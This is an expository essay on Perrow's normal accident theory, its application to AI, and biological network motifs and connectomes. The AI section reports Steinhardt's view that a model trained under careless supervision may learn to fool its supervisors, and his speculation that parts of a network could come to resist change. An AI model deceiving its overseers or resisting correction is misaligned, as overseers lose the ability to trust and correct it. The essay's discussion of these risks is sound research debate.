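Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals aren't adjusted for how much the Navy flew, and some of the drop came from better equipment, such as angled flight decks that let a pilot who missed the landing go round again.

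*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) raises the more serious objection that these organisations do not run the kind of system Perrow was worried about. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. If these systems are loosely coupled, their safety supports Perrow's argument. Perrow himself cited air traffic control as a system that people had made less complex and less tightly coupled.

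But Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy. Engineers can instead replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary connections, or use plugs that fit only the right socket. Several of these remedies make a system simpler. This seems a stronger reply to Perrow than the carriers are, because it lets engineers change the properties he blamed for accidents.

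### Nuclear weapons

In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reproduces his list of their disagreements, which include these:

| Question | High-reliability theory | Perrow's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Can organisations prevent serious accidents? | Yes, through good design and management | Not in complex, tightly coupled systems |
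| Does safety come first? | Yes | It competes with other goals |
| Do backups help? | Yes, they can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | They often cause accidents by adding complexity and encouraging risk-taking |
| Do organisations learn from accidents? | Yes, helped by simulations | Denial and faulty reporting get in the way |

Sagan had expected less trouble than he found, and most of his evidence favoured Perrow. One case involved the radar station at Thule in Greenland, which was there to detect Soviet missiles. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby so that, if it lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion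 would have caused the kind of false alarm that the bomber was meant to prevent.

Some of the dangers came more from priorities than from complexity. Borrie recounts that in the 1970s the Air Force resisted proposals for extra safety devices in warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons. Sagan's *Limits of safety* (1995) lists the self-interest of an organisation's members as a limit on safety, alongside complexity and tight coupling.

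Still, no nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. When a B-52 dropped two bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, a single low-voltage switch stopped one of them from detonating after its other safety systems had failed. Near misses like this can't easily settle the argument, because optimists can point to the safeguard that worked and pessimists to the ones that failed. Sagan concluded that people who believe the weapons can be managed safely forever should have to prove it, instead of citing "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

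### Can Perrow's claim be refuted?

Suppose a technology has a fixed chance $p$ of a serious accident each year. The chance of at least one accident in $n$ years is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The probability of at least one accident approaches certainty over time for any annual risk $p$ above zero. It reaches 50% after about 69 years if the annual risk is 1%, and after about 693,000 years if the risk is one in a million. An accident is "inevitable" in both cases, so calling it that gives very little help in deciding which technologies to give up. No accident-free period could disprove the claim, either.

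The reasoning can also become circular if people judge how tightly coupled a system is by whether it has had an accident. In a fair test, researchers would rate systems on both dimensions in advance and then compare their accident rates.

Some of the more specific predictions have done badly. In 1981 Perrow expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years, but "near accident" is too vague to score. According to the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* review, the NRC itself estimated in 1985 that there was at least a 50% chance of an American accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005. None had happened by 2026. If the chance were 50% every twenty years, there would be a 25% chance of no such accident in forty years, so the absence of one is mild evidence that the risk was lower than the NRC thought, or that the reforms after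 1979 reduced it.

The same review says that Perrow thought airlines had failed to improve their safety record. Since the decade in which he wrote, the number of passenger boardings per death has risen about eighteenfold. He expected chemical accidents to kill hundreds of people at most, as a rule, but within a year of his book's publication a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. In 1999, according to Princeton University Press' *Normal Accidents* page, he regarded the Y2K problem as the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. Computers that stored years as two digits were liable to mistake 2000 for 1900. Organisations spent years repairing them, and the date passed with only minor faults.

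MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) took the opposite view of Perrow's record, saying that Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor, the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had borne out his warnings perfectly. But in 1994 Perrow had denied that these were system accidents, and blamed leaders who had not tried very hard to prevent them. The night before *Challenger* flew, for example, engineers argued against the launch because they feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in its boosters.

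The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are difficult to classify. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. It pushed the nose down repeatedly on both flights, and the crashes killed 346 people.

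The Lion Air pilots were in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. The bad sensor also triggered a stall warning and conflicting speed readings, and their manuals didn't explain MCAS. But a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and the company had assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds. So the accident baffled the pilots, although the plane's designers could easily have understood it.

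The failure of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991 was simpler still. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 goes on for ever, as one third does in decimal, and the computer cut it short. That produced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

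$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}$$

An incoming Scud missile travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the Patriot searched for it in the wrong part of the sky. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

*Machine Failing*, a study of accidents involving military software, notes that specialists already knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The study concludes that Perrow's theory doesn't explain the accident, because people understood the fault, and that high-reliability theory doesn't either, because the trouble lay in poor contact between the soldiers and the contractor's programmers. The argument against high-reliability theory is less persuasive, since getting warnings to the people who need them is much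 of what that theory recommends.

Dhahran and the 737 MAX suggest that Perrow's theory covers a smaller share of disasters than its fame implies, and that people often fail to act on dangers they already understand. The two cases don't rule out system accidents.

### Applying the theory to AI

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's two dimensions. They judged AI models to be highly complex. Translation software, for instance, used to work in separate stages whose results programmers could check, but now a single network does the whole job. They thought AI was still loosely coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another. They expected the coupling to tighten, and it has, as developers now routinely let models pass work to one another and operate other software without waiting for a person.

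They added two risk factors. One is availability, since far more people can run an AI model than a reactor. The other is incompleteness, because developers release models that work only some of the time. They asked whether people would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80% of the time, and answered that it might depend on what happened the rest of the time. To keep coupling loose, they suggested that a car controlled through a language model ask the driver to confirm certain actions. That would help only if the driver had time to respond and could tell whether the action was sensible. Their evidence consists of individual incidents, such as children ordering toys through a voice assistant, so it can't show whether more tightly coupled AI products have more accidents.

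Perrow's theory also must be extended somewhat to cover the inside of a neural network. The accidents he describes begin when parts fail, but a network can give a disastrous answer even when none of its weights has changed since training. Dulac and colleagues similarly note that the parts of machines in general can interact dangerously when none of them has failed.

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued more broadly that neural networks are complex adaptive systems, meaning systems of many interacting components that adjust to one another and to their surroundings. Dan Hendrycks, one of the sceptics about explaining huge models, had championed this view as a student in Steinhardt's lab. Steinhardt's other examples include traffic, ecosystems and financial markets, which tend to respond to interference in ways nobody wanted. New roads built to relieve a city's congestion,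 for instance, can attract enough new drivers to make it worse.

He argued that the usual engineering methods do not solve this problem. Engineers divide a system into modules, but in an adaptive system the modules adjust to one another and the divisions break down. Engineers also add backups, but networks often learn several copies of the same function without being designed to, which makes the networks harder to analyse and change. He recommended supervising a model well from the start of its training, because a model that begins with careless supervisors may learn to fool them and then get better at it as their supervision improves. He also thought developers should consider not building some systems.

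One critic replied that the argument is partly circular, since people often call a system complex because they find it hard to understand and control. This criticism applies to one of Steinhardt's two hallmarks of complex systems, that their large-scale behaviour does not reduce easily to the behaviour of their parts. But researchers can look for the other hallmark, feedback between components, without first deciding whether a system is hard to control.

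The same critic objected that Steinhardt's examples mostly describe a single attempt at control, although people can learn from one attempt and try another. Traffic supports this objection. When Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the city centre in 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Repeated attempts are less reassuring where one failure could be disastrous, or where the system also adapts to each attempt, as bacteria do when they evolve resistance to antibiotics.

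Steinhardt himself also raised the objection that drivers, animals and companies pursue their own goals, whereas neurons in a network do not. He answered that groups of neurons might come to act like agents, and compared them to the compulsions of a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which can seem to defend themselves against treatment. This is only an analogy, and he acknowledged that neural networks did not yet commonly resist change. His stronger point was that networks operate among people who do have goals, such as users who try to get around a model's safeguards. That makes it harder to predict what will happen when people use a model, but it is no reason to think that researchers can't work out how the model computes its answers.

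## The recurring circuits that made parts of biology understandable

A synthetic biologist once evolved an electronic circuit on a computer. He used a genetic algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a population of designs, keeps the ones that work best and repeats this over many generations. He printed the winning circuit and asked a colleague in electrical engineering to work out what it did. The engineer refused, "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans".

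In *Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, John Wentworth (2019) recalls hearing the biologist tell this story in a talk. The biologist thought organisms were like the circuit: because evolution connects parts at random, people can take a cell apart or simulate it, but have no reason to expect any deeper understanding. Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, used to agree and to say the same about neural networks. He changed his mind largely because of the biologist Uri Alon's textbook, *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. Alon argues that although evolution tinkers at random, it repeatedly arrives at a small set of circuits, and that people can learn what those circuits do.

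### Patterns in a bacterium's gene network

The gut bacterium *E. coli* can make about 4,500 kinds of protein, but it makes many of them only when it needs them. For example, it produces its machinery for digesting lactose when lactose is plentiful and glucose, which it prefers, is scarce. About 300 proteins called transcription factors control this production. Each turns certain genes on or off in response to particular conditions, such as starvation or damaged DNA. Some control the genes for other transcription factors, so they form a network that can carry out logical operations. If either of two factors can block a third, for instance, the cell makes the third only when both of the others are absent.

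A mutation can easily connect almost any transcription factor to almost any gene, so a tangled network would not be surprising. Alon looked for order in part of the network, mapped as 424 nodes and 519 connections. Each node is an operon, a group of neighbouring genes that the cell switches on together. Each connection runs from an operon that makes a transcription factor to an operon that the factor controls.

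He compared the map with random networks of the same size. Suppose someone draws 519 arrows and picks both ends of each one at random. The chance that an arrow ends at the node where it began is 1 in 424, so the expected number of nodes that control themselves is

$$\frac{519}{424} \approx 1.2$$

with a typical variation of about 1.1 either way. The real network has 40.

The other striking pattern is the feed-forward loop, in which X controls Y, and both X and Y control Z. There are about $424^3$ ways to choose X, Y and Z, and each of the three arrows is present with probability $519/424^2$. The expected number of feed-forward loops is therefore

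$$424^3 \times \left(\frac{519}{424^2}\right)^3 = \left(\frac{519}{424}\right)^3 \approx 1.8$$

Alon's own figure for the number expected by chance is 1.7 ± 1.3, which is what one gets by rounding 519/424 to 1.2 first. The real network has 42. *Network Motifs* (Milo and colleagues, 2002) introduced the name "motif" for a small wiring pattern that occurs far more often than chance would produce.

The number of loops expected by chance depends on how the network is randomized. In the real network, a few transcription factors control dozens of operons each, while most operons control nothing, and this unevenness alone creates extra loops. A fairer comparison preserves the unevenness by repeatedly picking two arrows, say from A to B and from C to D, and swapping their ends, so that they run from A to D and from C to B. Every node keeps the same number of arrows going in and out, and after enough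 swaps the network is otherwise random. Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup (2019), in *Network motifs and their origins*, note that ecologists had used this method since the 1970s and 1980s to test whether competing species avoid each other's islands. When Alon's group applied it to *E. coli*, the expected number of feed-forward loops rose to about seven, compared with 40 in the version of the map they were using.

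Even that baseline may make motifs look more significant than they are. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, objected that feed-forward loops can become common without evolution favouring them if nodes connect mostly to their neighbours. Alon's group replied in the same issue of *Science* (Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2004).

One way to test the objection is to count feedback loops, in which X controls Y, Y controls Z, and Z controls X. If the arrows joining three neighbours point at random, a quarter of the triangles will be feedback loops. So if clustering alone had produced the 42 feed-forward loops, it should also have produced about 14 feedback loops, but the *E. coli* map has none. This isn't conclusive, because most operons in the map control nothing, so they can't be part of a feedback loop. Clustering and a strict hierarchy could together produce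 the same result.

The dispute has gone on for two decades. In *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, Konagurthu and Lesk (2008) found that some supposed motifs are about as common in random networks as in natural ones. The *E. coli* result has held up better. In *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, Stivala and Lomi (2021) fitted a single statistical model that included several tendencies at once, including the unevenness in how many arrows each node has. Feed-forward loops and self-control were both still more common than the other tendencies would explain. The model didn't include where the genes are in the cell or on the chromosome, so the objection about neighbours remains partly open.

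Another approach avoids choosing a baseline in advance. If motifs really recur, they should make the network's description shorter, as the repeated blocks do in Herbert Simon's square of letters. Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2024), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, applied this approach to wiring diagrams of the nervous systems of small animals such as worms and fruit flies. They could compress every diagram to some extent. They found motifs in most of them, but no significant evidence of any in several of the smaller ones.

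A reader of Wentworth's review raised the more basic problem that the map includes only the connections biologists have found. Loops and tangled connections are harder to detect, so the map may look tidier than the cell. If the same 424 nodes really had twice as many connections, chance alone would give about 15 feed-forward loops instead of two. The true count would go up too, since adding connections never removes a loop, but nobody can say by how much without finding the missing ones.

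### How a feed-forward loop ignores brief signals

Most of Alon's book is about what the motifs do, which can't be learned just from knowing that they are common. Each of the three arrows in a feed-forward loop can switch a gene on or off, which makes eight types of loop. Two of these types account for about 80% of the loops in the *E. coli* map. In one of the two, all three arrows switch genes on. Suppose also that Z needs both X and Y to turn on, an arrangement engineers call an AND gate.

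A signal arrives at time zero and activates X. The cell then starts to make Y at a constant rate $\beta$, and it loses Y at a rate $\alpha$ for each unit present, mostly because the cell is growing and diluting its contents:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \beta - \alpha Y$$

Starting from nothing, the amount of Y climbs towards a maximum of $Y_{\max} = \beta/\alpha$:

$$Y(t) = Y_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha t}\right)$$

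Z turns on only when Y reaches some threshold $K$. Setting $Y(T) = K$ and solving for $T$ gives the delay:

$$T = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{Y_{\max}}{Y_{\max} - K}$$

If the cell divides every 30 minutes, then $\alpha = \ln 2/30$, or about 0.023 per minute. With a threshold at a fifth of the maximum, the delay is about 9.7 minutes. A signal that lasts five minutes activates X, but Y never reaches the threshold and Z stays off. When a long signal ends, X stops working and the AND gate turns off, so production of Z stops immediately. The circuit therefore delays only switching on, which keeps the cell from building proteins in response to a passing fluctuation. Mutations can adjust the delay by changing the threshold. A threshold at half the maximum would make it 30 minutes.

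Alon's group found this behaviour in living bacteria. The genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose are part of a feed-forward loop with an AND gate, while the genes for lactose respond to the same starvation signal without such a loop. After the signal arrived, the arabinose genes switched on about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes, but they showed no such delay in switching off.

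Self-control also has a simple use, which is to help a cell reach the right amount of a protein quickly. Most of the 40 self-controlling operons in the map repress themselves, so the cell makes less of a protein once it has enough. An ordinary gene in the same bacterium takes 30 minutes to bring its protein to half the final level. A gene that represses itself can start at five times the rate and cut back when the protein reaches its target level, so it gets to the halfway point in under five minutes.

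These derivations needed the AND gate, the direction of each effect, the rate of dilution and the threshold as well as the wiring diagram. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, showed how much such details can matter in the bi-fan, in which two transcription factors both control the same two genes. They used a model of about 30 equations and five variants based on examples from yeast, and found no characteristic behaviour. For example, when both factors promoted a gene, the gene might need both of them or either one, and the two versions responded in opposite ways when only one factor was present. Ingram and colleagues concluded that researchers can infer little about what a network does from a list of its motifs unless they also measure the reaction rates, which is hard to do on a large scale.

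Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, replied that structure does fix some broader properties. They examined all 104 possible three-node patterns for properties such as the lengths of the repeating cycles each can settle into. The results are mathematically interesting, but they are far from showing that a particular loop in a particular cell is there to keep the cell from responding to short bursts of starvation.

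Some loops may have no use. National Geographic's *Waiting for the Electrician, or Someone Like Him* reports on scientists who examined motifs in networks that pump out toxins or start cell division. The important signal processing did not happen inside the motif in any of their cases. It also mentions Dutch researchers who argued that feed-forward loops are a side effect of how genomes evolve. For example, suppose X controls both itself and Z, and a copying error duplicates X. The copy, Y, inherits X's connections, so X and Y control each other and both control Z. If Y later loses its control over X, a feed-forward loop remains, whether or not it helps the cell. *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?* adds that even if evolution preserved every connection for a reason, it need not have preserved the loop as a unit.

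The origin of a loop matters less than it might seem for understanding how a cell works, because a loop that arose by accident will still delay Z if the gate and the threshold are right. But the objections mean that a motif only suggests what part of the network might be doing, and someone has to check. Even so, a short list of plausible functions is much better than no list, which is what the engineer expected to start with.

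### Circuits that keep working when their parts vary

Cells are noisy, and the number of copies of a protein can differ widely between two otherwise identical bacteria. Many of Alon's best examples are circuits that give the right result despite this noise.

One of these is exact adaptation. A bacterium looking for food has to notice small changes in the concentration of a chemical when the background concentration may vary a thousandfold. To do this it responds to a change and then goes back to its usual state, even if the chemical stays at the new level. Call the response $x$, its usual level $x_0$ and the input $u$. A second quantity inside the cell, $y$, works against the response:

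$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u - y - \gamma x$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k(x - x_0)$$

Here $\gamma$ and $k$ are positive constants. As long as $x$ is above $x_0$, $y$ keeps growing and pushes $x$ back down. The system can come to rest only when $y$ stops changing, which requires $x = x_0$, regardless of the input or $k$. If $\gamma = 1$, $x_0 = 5$ and the input is 10, $y$ settles at 5. If the input then jumps to 20, $x$ rises and then returns to 5, while $y$ settles at 15.

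A simpler circuit, in which $y$ is just proportional to $x$, doesn't manage this. If $y = cx$, the response settles at $u/(\gamma + c)$, so doubling the input permanently doubles the response. What makes the first circuit work is that $y$ adds up all the past errors:

$$y(t) = y(0) + k\int_0^t (x - x_0)\,ds$$

Engineers call this integral feedback and use it in cruise control. In 2000 the control theorist John Doyle and three colleagues showed mathematically that a system needs some form of it to adapt exactly regardless of how its parts vary. This fits a 1999 experiment in which Alon and others widely varied the amount of one of the proteins that *E. coli* uses to steer. The time the bacteria took to adapt changed, but they still adapted accurately.

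Much larger organisms use the same principle. People's blood glucose returns to about 5 millimoles per litre even when they change how much they eat or exercise. According to Wentworth, $y$ here is the number of insulin-making beta cells in the pancreas. These cells slowly multiply when glucose is too high and slowly die off when it is too low. The body controls calcium in nearly the same way, with a different hormone.

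The glucose circuit has a weakness that follows from its design. A mutant beta cell that always read glucose as too high would keep multiplying and could take over the tissue. Beta cells die when they sense very high glucose, which removes such mutants. But if glucose really does stay very high for a long time, healthy cells die too, the body makes less insulin, and glucose climbs further. Wentworth equates this spiral with type 2 diabetes, but that is too simple because the disease also involves tissues that have stopped responding well to insulin. Still, the explanation of how the circuit holds glucose steady also shows one way it can fail, and people want this kind of understanding of a safety-critical machine.

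Some designs look wasteful until one sees what they protect against. Certain receptors on a cell's surface both activate a signalling molecule inside the cell and deactivate it again. Let there be $R$ receptors and $T$ signalling molecules, of which $S$ are active. If each receptor activates molecules at a rate $a$ and deactivates them at a rate $d$, the two processes balance when

$$aR(T - S) = dRS$$

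The number of receptors cancels, which leaves

$$S = \frac{a}{a + d}\,T$$

The signal from outside changes $a$ and $d$, so it still gets through. But a cell with 20% more receptors than average reads the same signal as any other cell. If the receptor only activated molecules, that cell could read the signal as 20% stronger than it is.

Kinetic proofreading also seems wasteful. A ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, might pick the wrong ingredient about 1% of the time if it relied on binding alone. Instead, it carries out an extra reaction that takes energy and time. The wrong ingredients bind less tightly, so most of them fall off during the wait. If they are a hundred times less likely than the right ones to stay attached, the error rate drops from 1% to about 0.01%. Nigel Goldenfeld (2007), reviewing *An Introduction to Systems Biology* for other physicists, credits the idea to the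 physicist John Hopfield and praises the book for comparing its models with plenty of experimental data.

### Why evolution might produce such order

Wentworth's general explanation is that very few designs are robust. Many circuits may adapt when every protein is in exactly the right amount, but far fewer still adapt when the amounts are wrong. Since real cells have to cope with noise, evolution ends up with the same few designs.

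His evidence includes a computer search for circuits that can lay out the body of an embryo. In the basic arrangement, one group of cells releases a chemical, and nearby cells become different types depending on how much of it reaches them. If the source releases too much, the boundary between types moves, and the animal might end up with a large rib and a small gap. Researchers tried a great many combinations of reaction rates. The boundary stayed in place for only a few small groups of similar combinations, and the circuits in all of them worked in much the same way.

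This is a good reason to expect order in circuits that nobody has looked at yet, but a weaker reason to expect that people will be able to understand them. The search covered only the kinds of circuit that researchers had thought to write down, and a task's only robust solution could be enormously complicated.

Alon has a further explanation for why biological circuits come in separable parts, the property that Simon called near-decomposability. Genetic algorithms usually don't produce it, which is part of why the engineer's printout looked so bad. Wentworth's companion post, *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), describes experiments that Nadav Kashtan and Alon published in 2005. They evolved logic circuits on a computer. Circuits evolved toward one fixed goal were tangled. Then Kashtan and Alon changed the goal every 20 generations, always to another goal made from the same smaller tasks. One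 goal, for example, was to report whether two inputs differed *and* two others differed, and the next replaced "and" with "or". The circuits then developed separate modules for the smaller tasks. They also reached a given level of performance faster than under a fixed goal, even though they had to readjust after each change.

If nature works this way, organisms should be modular where the demands on them vary independently and tangled where the demands stay the same. *Evolution of Modularity* gives examples of both. An animal that moves to a new habitat may have to eat different food while breathing the same air, and animals have separate organs for digestion and breathing. Bacteria, which pursue different chemicals in different places, have separate components for sensing, processing and swimming. The ribosome's job, by contrast, has hardly changed, and most of its pieces have no obvious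 function of their own. However, Wentworth had seen no quantitative evidence that demands varied this way during real evolution, and it is easy to find examples that fit an explanation once you have it.

At least one rival explanation is that modularity comes from pressure to limit the number of connections. In 2013 the computer scientist Jeff Clune and two colleagues evolved networks toward a fixed goal but penalised them for each connection. These networks also became much more modular than networks selected on performance alone. Brains do face this pressure, because they have to grow and feed their connections. Wentworth thinks it is a plausible cause of modularity in brains but doubts that it explains modularity across the rest of biology.

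Understanding a biological system may not require dividing it into modules. Biologists can't identify the function of most of the ribosome's pieces, yet they can explain how it keeps its error rate down. The explanation relies only on an irreversible reaction and a delay, and it holds whatever the individual pieces do.

Wentworth takes all this as a reason to expect that people can understand neural networks too. Training, like evolution, keeps whatever works, and a network has to work on varied inputs. Kashtan and Alon's result complicates the comparison, because the circuits and small neural networks they evolved became modular only when the goal changed in a particular way. It is not obvious whether training an AI model is more like evolving toward a fixed goal or a changing one. A language model has a single measure of error throughout, but its training texts pose many different tasks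 that share subtasks.

### Does order mean that people can understand it?

Another reader of the review noticed that it seemed to defend both the claim that biological systems aren't random, because their features serve purposes, and the claim that people can understand them with enough effort. Even someone who thought cells were a hopeless mess would expect most surviving features to be useful, so evidence of purpose does little to support the second claim. Wentworth answered that he meant the second claim, and that purpose mattered mainly as a way to approach it.

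A system can be far from random and still be hard to understand. A short program and a key produce all of a good cipher's output, but it looks like noise to anyone without the key. By contrast, someone can look at a feed-forward loop, derive what it should do and then check that in a living cell. The statistics on motifs show only that the network is not random. The evidence that people understand parts of it comes from worked examples, such as the arabinose genes and the steering of bacteria.

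A third reader thought the claim about understanding was trivial, because a clever person can work out any mechanism given enough time. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that the shortest complete description of an organism might have been too long for anyone to hold in mind, in which case a book explaining it would have read like thousands of pages of noise. He thinks the existence of shorter explanations for so much of what cells do is a discovery about cells.

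It is harder to say how much of biology can be understood, because the worked examples come from a textbook. A reader named Ofer pointed out that textbooks cover mechanisms researchers already understand, and that they would leave out others that may be far more opaque. His example was whatever happened in John von Neumann's brain when von Neumann invented cellular automata. Ofer thought this was a closer match to an artificial neural network than a bacterium's sugar genes are.

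Ofer's objection seems right, because biology is so large that Alon could have filled the same book whether people can understand nine-tenths of it or only a hundredth. But the book does refute the engineer's reason for refusing, since nobody designed *E. coli* to be understandable either. To estimate the share that people can understand, someone would have to choose a sample of mechanisms before knowing which ones people had come to understand, and then count those.

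Wentworth replied that the existence of unexplained mechanisms doesn't show that they are opaque, because there will always be some until people have understood them all. He accepts that some systems are opaque, such as pseudorandom number generators, and that failure to explain something is evidence that it is opaque, though how strong the evidence is depends on who tried, how hard, and what they stood to gain. But he had often argued that systems in several fields were too opaque for people to understand, and had usually turned out to be wrong. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because an explanation can prove such a prediction wrong at any time, but only a mathematical proof could show that it was right.

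## Living and evolved systems that resist explanation despite good data

Alon worked from a partial map of a bacterium's genes. For a few other living things, biologists have a nearly complete parts list or wiring diagram but still can't explain how the whole works.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and its usual form has exactly 302 neurons. Around 1971, biologists in Cambridge, England, were trying to trace every connection between them. Gerry Rubin, then a student there, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that they had bought a giant computer for the job, but realised after about two years that it was far too weak and switched to photographic prints and coloured markers. They published the wiring in 1986.

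According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, this first map left a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Researchers have since mapped several individual worms, but a 2019 review, *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, concluded that the wiring could not predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

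Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how far off the predictions were. They genetically modified worms so that light would activate a neuron and active neurons would glow. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough for them to call the two connected.

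They compared these responses with a simulation based on the wiring. It used the number of contacts between neurons, guessed from gene activity whether each contact excites or inhibits, and followed signals along every route. They scored the agreement with a standard measure:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum(\text{measured} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum(\text{measured} - \text{average})^2}$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The predictions from the wiring scored below 0.

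The wiring still had some predictive value. Pairs of neurons with stronger responses in the simulation tended to have stronger measured responses, and directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other. But many directly connected pairs showed no response. Even when Randi and colleagues fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, the agreement was still poor.

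One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells the neurons don't touch. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it set off strong responses in three types of neuron that stayed quiet in the simulation. In mutant worms that can't release chemicals this way, those responses shrank or disappeared. The mutants' signals also matched the wiring somewhat better than ordinary worms' signals did.

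Much of the trouble with the worm therefore comes from missing data. A wiring diagram doesn't record how strong a connection is, whether it excites or inhibits, or where chemical signals drift. The map of measured signals, which captures all of these, predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. Some of the disagreement may come from the simulation's assumptions about timing, or from the modified worms, which were much less active than normal ones.

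Complexity could still be a problem once those gaps are filled. Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time, but a neuron may respond to several activated together in a way that can't be predicted from its responses to each one alone. At 30 seconds per test, activating each of the head's 188 neurons once takes about an hour and a half. Testing every pair would take six days, every group of three just over a year, and every group of four about 48 years. Biologists can avoid this work only if most combinations don't matter, which would be true if the nervous system were nearly decomposable.

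Researchers have made more progress with small groups of neurons. The 2025 paper *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core set of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. Without any stimulus, the simulated network settles into a state that favours going forwards, which agrees with earlier research.

### A fruit fly's brain on a computer

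In 2024 scientists published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a very simple simulation. Let $v$ be a neuron's voltage above its resting level and $g$ the signal reaching it from other neurons:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - v}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

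Here $T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5. When a neuron fires, it adds 0.275 millivolts to $g$ in the next neuron for each contact between them, or subtracts that amount if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires when $v$ reaches 7 millivolts. A single burst of size $g_0$ raises $v$ by at most

$$v_{\max} = g_0\left(\frac{\tau}{T}\right)^{T/(T-\tau)} \approx 0.16\,g_0$$

so a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory contacts are active at once. Every neuron follows the same rule. The 0.275 was the only number that Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust.

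The researchers tested the simulation mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted not to lift it, four did.

That is 95% correct, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, because only 14 types had any effect. The simulation found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm, which is more impressive. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were right, or 84% excluding this experiment.

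Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had linked one group of taste neurons to the fly's attraction to weak salt, but the simulation indicated that activating them would discourage feeding, and in living flies it did. The results also depended on the details of the wiring. With the correct connection strengths, activating the sugar neurons always activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths, this happened in only one of 100 simulations.

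The wrong predictions had understandable causes. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron alone can't change anything. The simulation also got another neuron wrong, which appears to rely on the kind of signalling chemicals that drift between cells in the worm.

The fly results look much better than the worm results partly because the tests were easier. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short routes from a sense organ to a muscle, whereas Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in every pair of neurons they measured. Good predictions about feeding don't show that anyone could explain how a fly learns or courts.

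In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*), which has more than 166,000 neurons (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). Within days, programmers had connected simulations of it to video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly in Beat Saber had been trained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of visual input.

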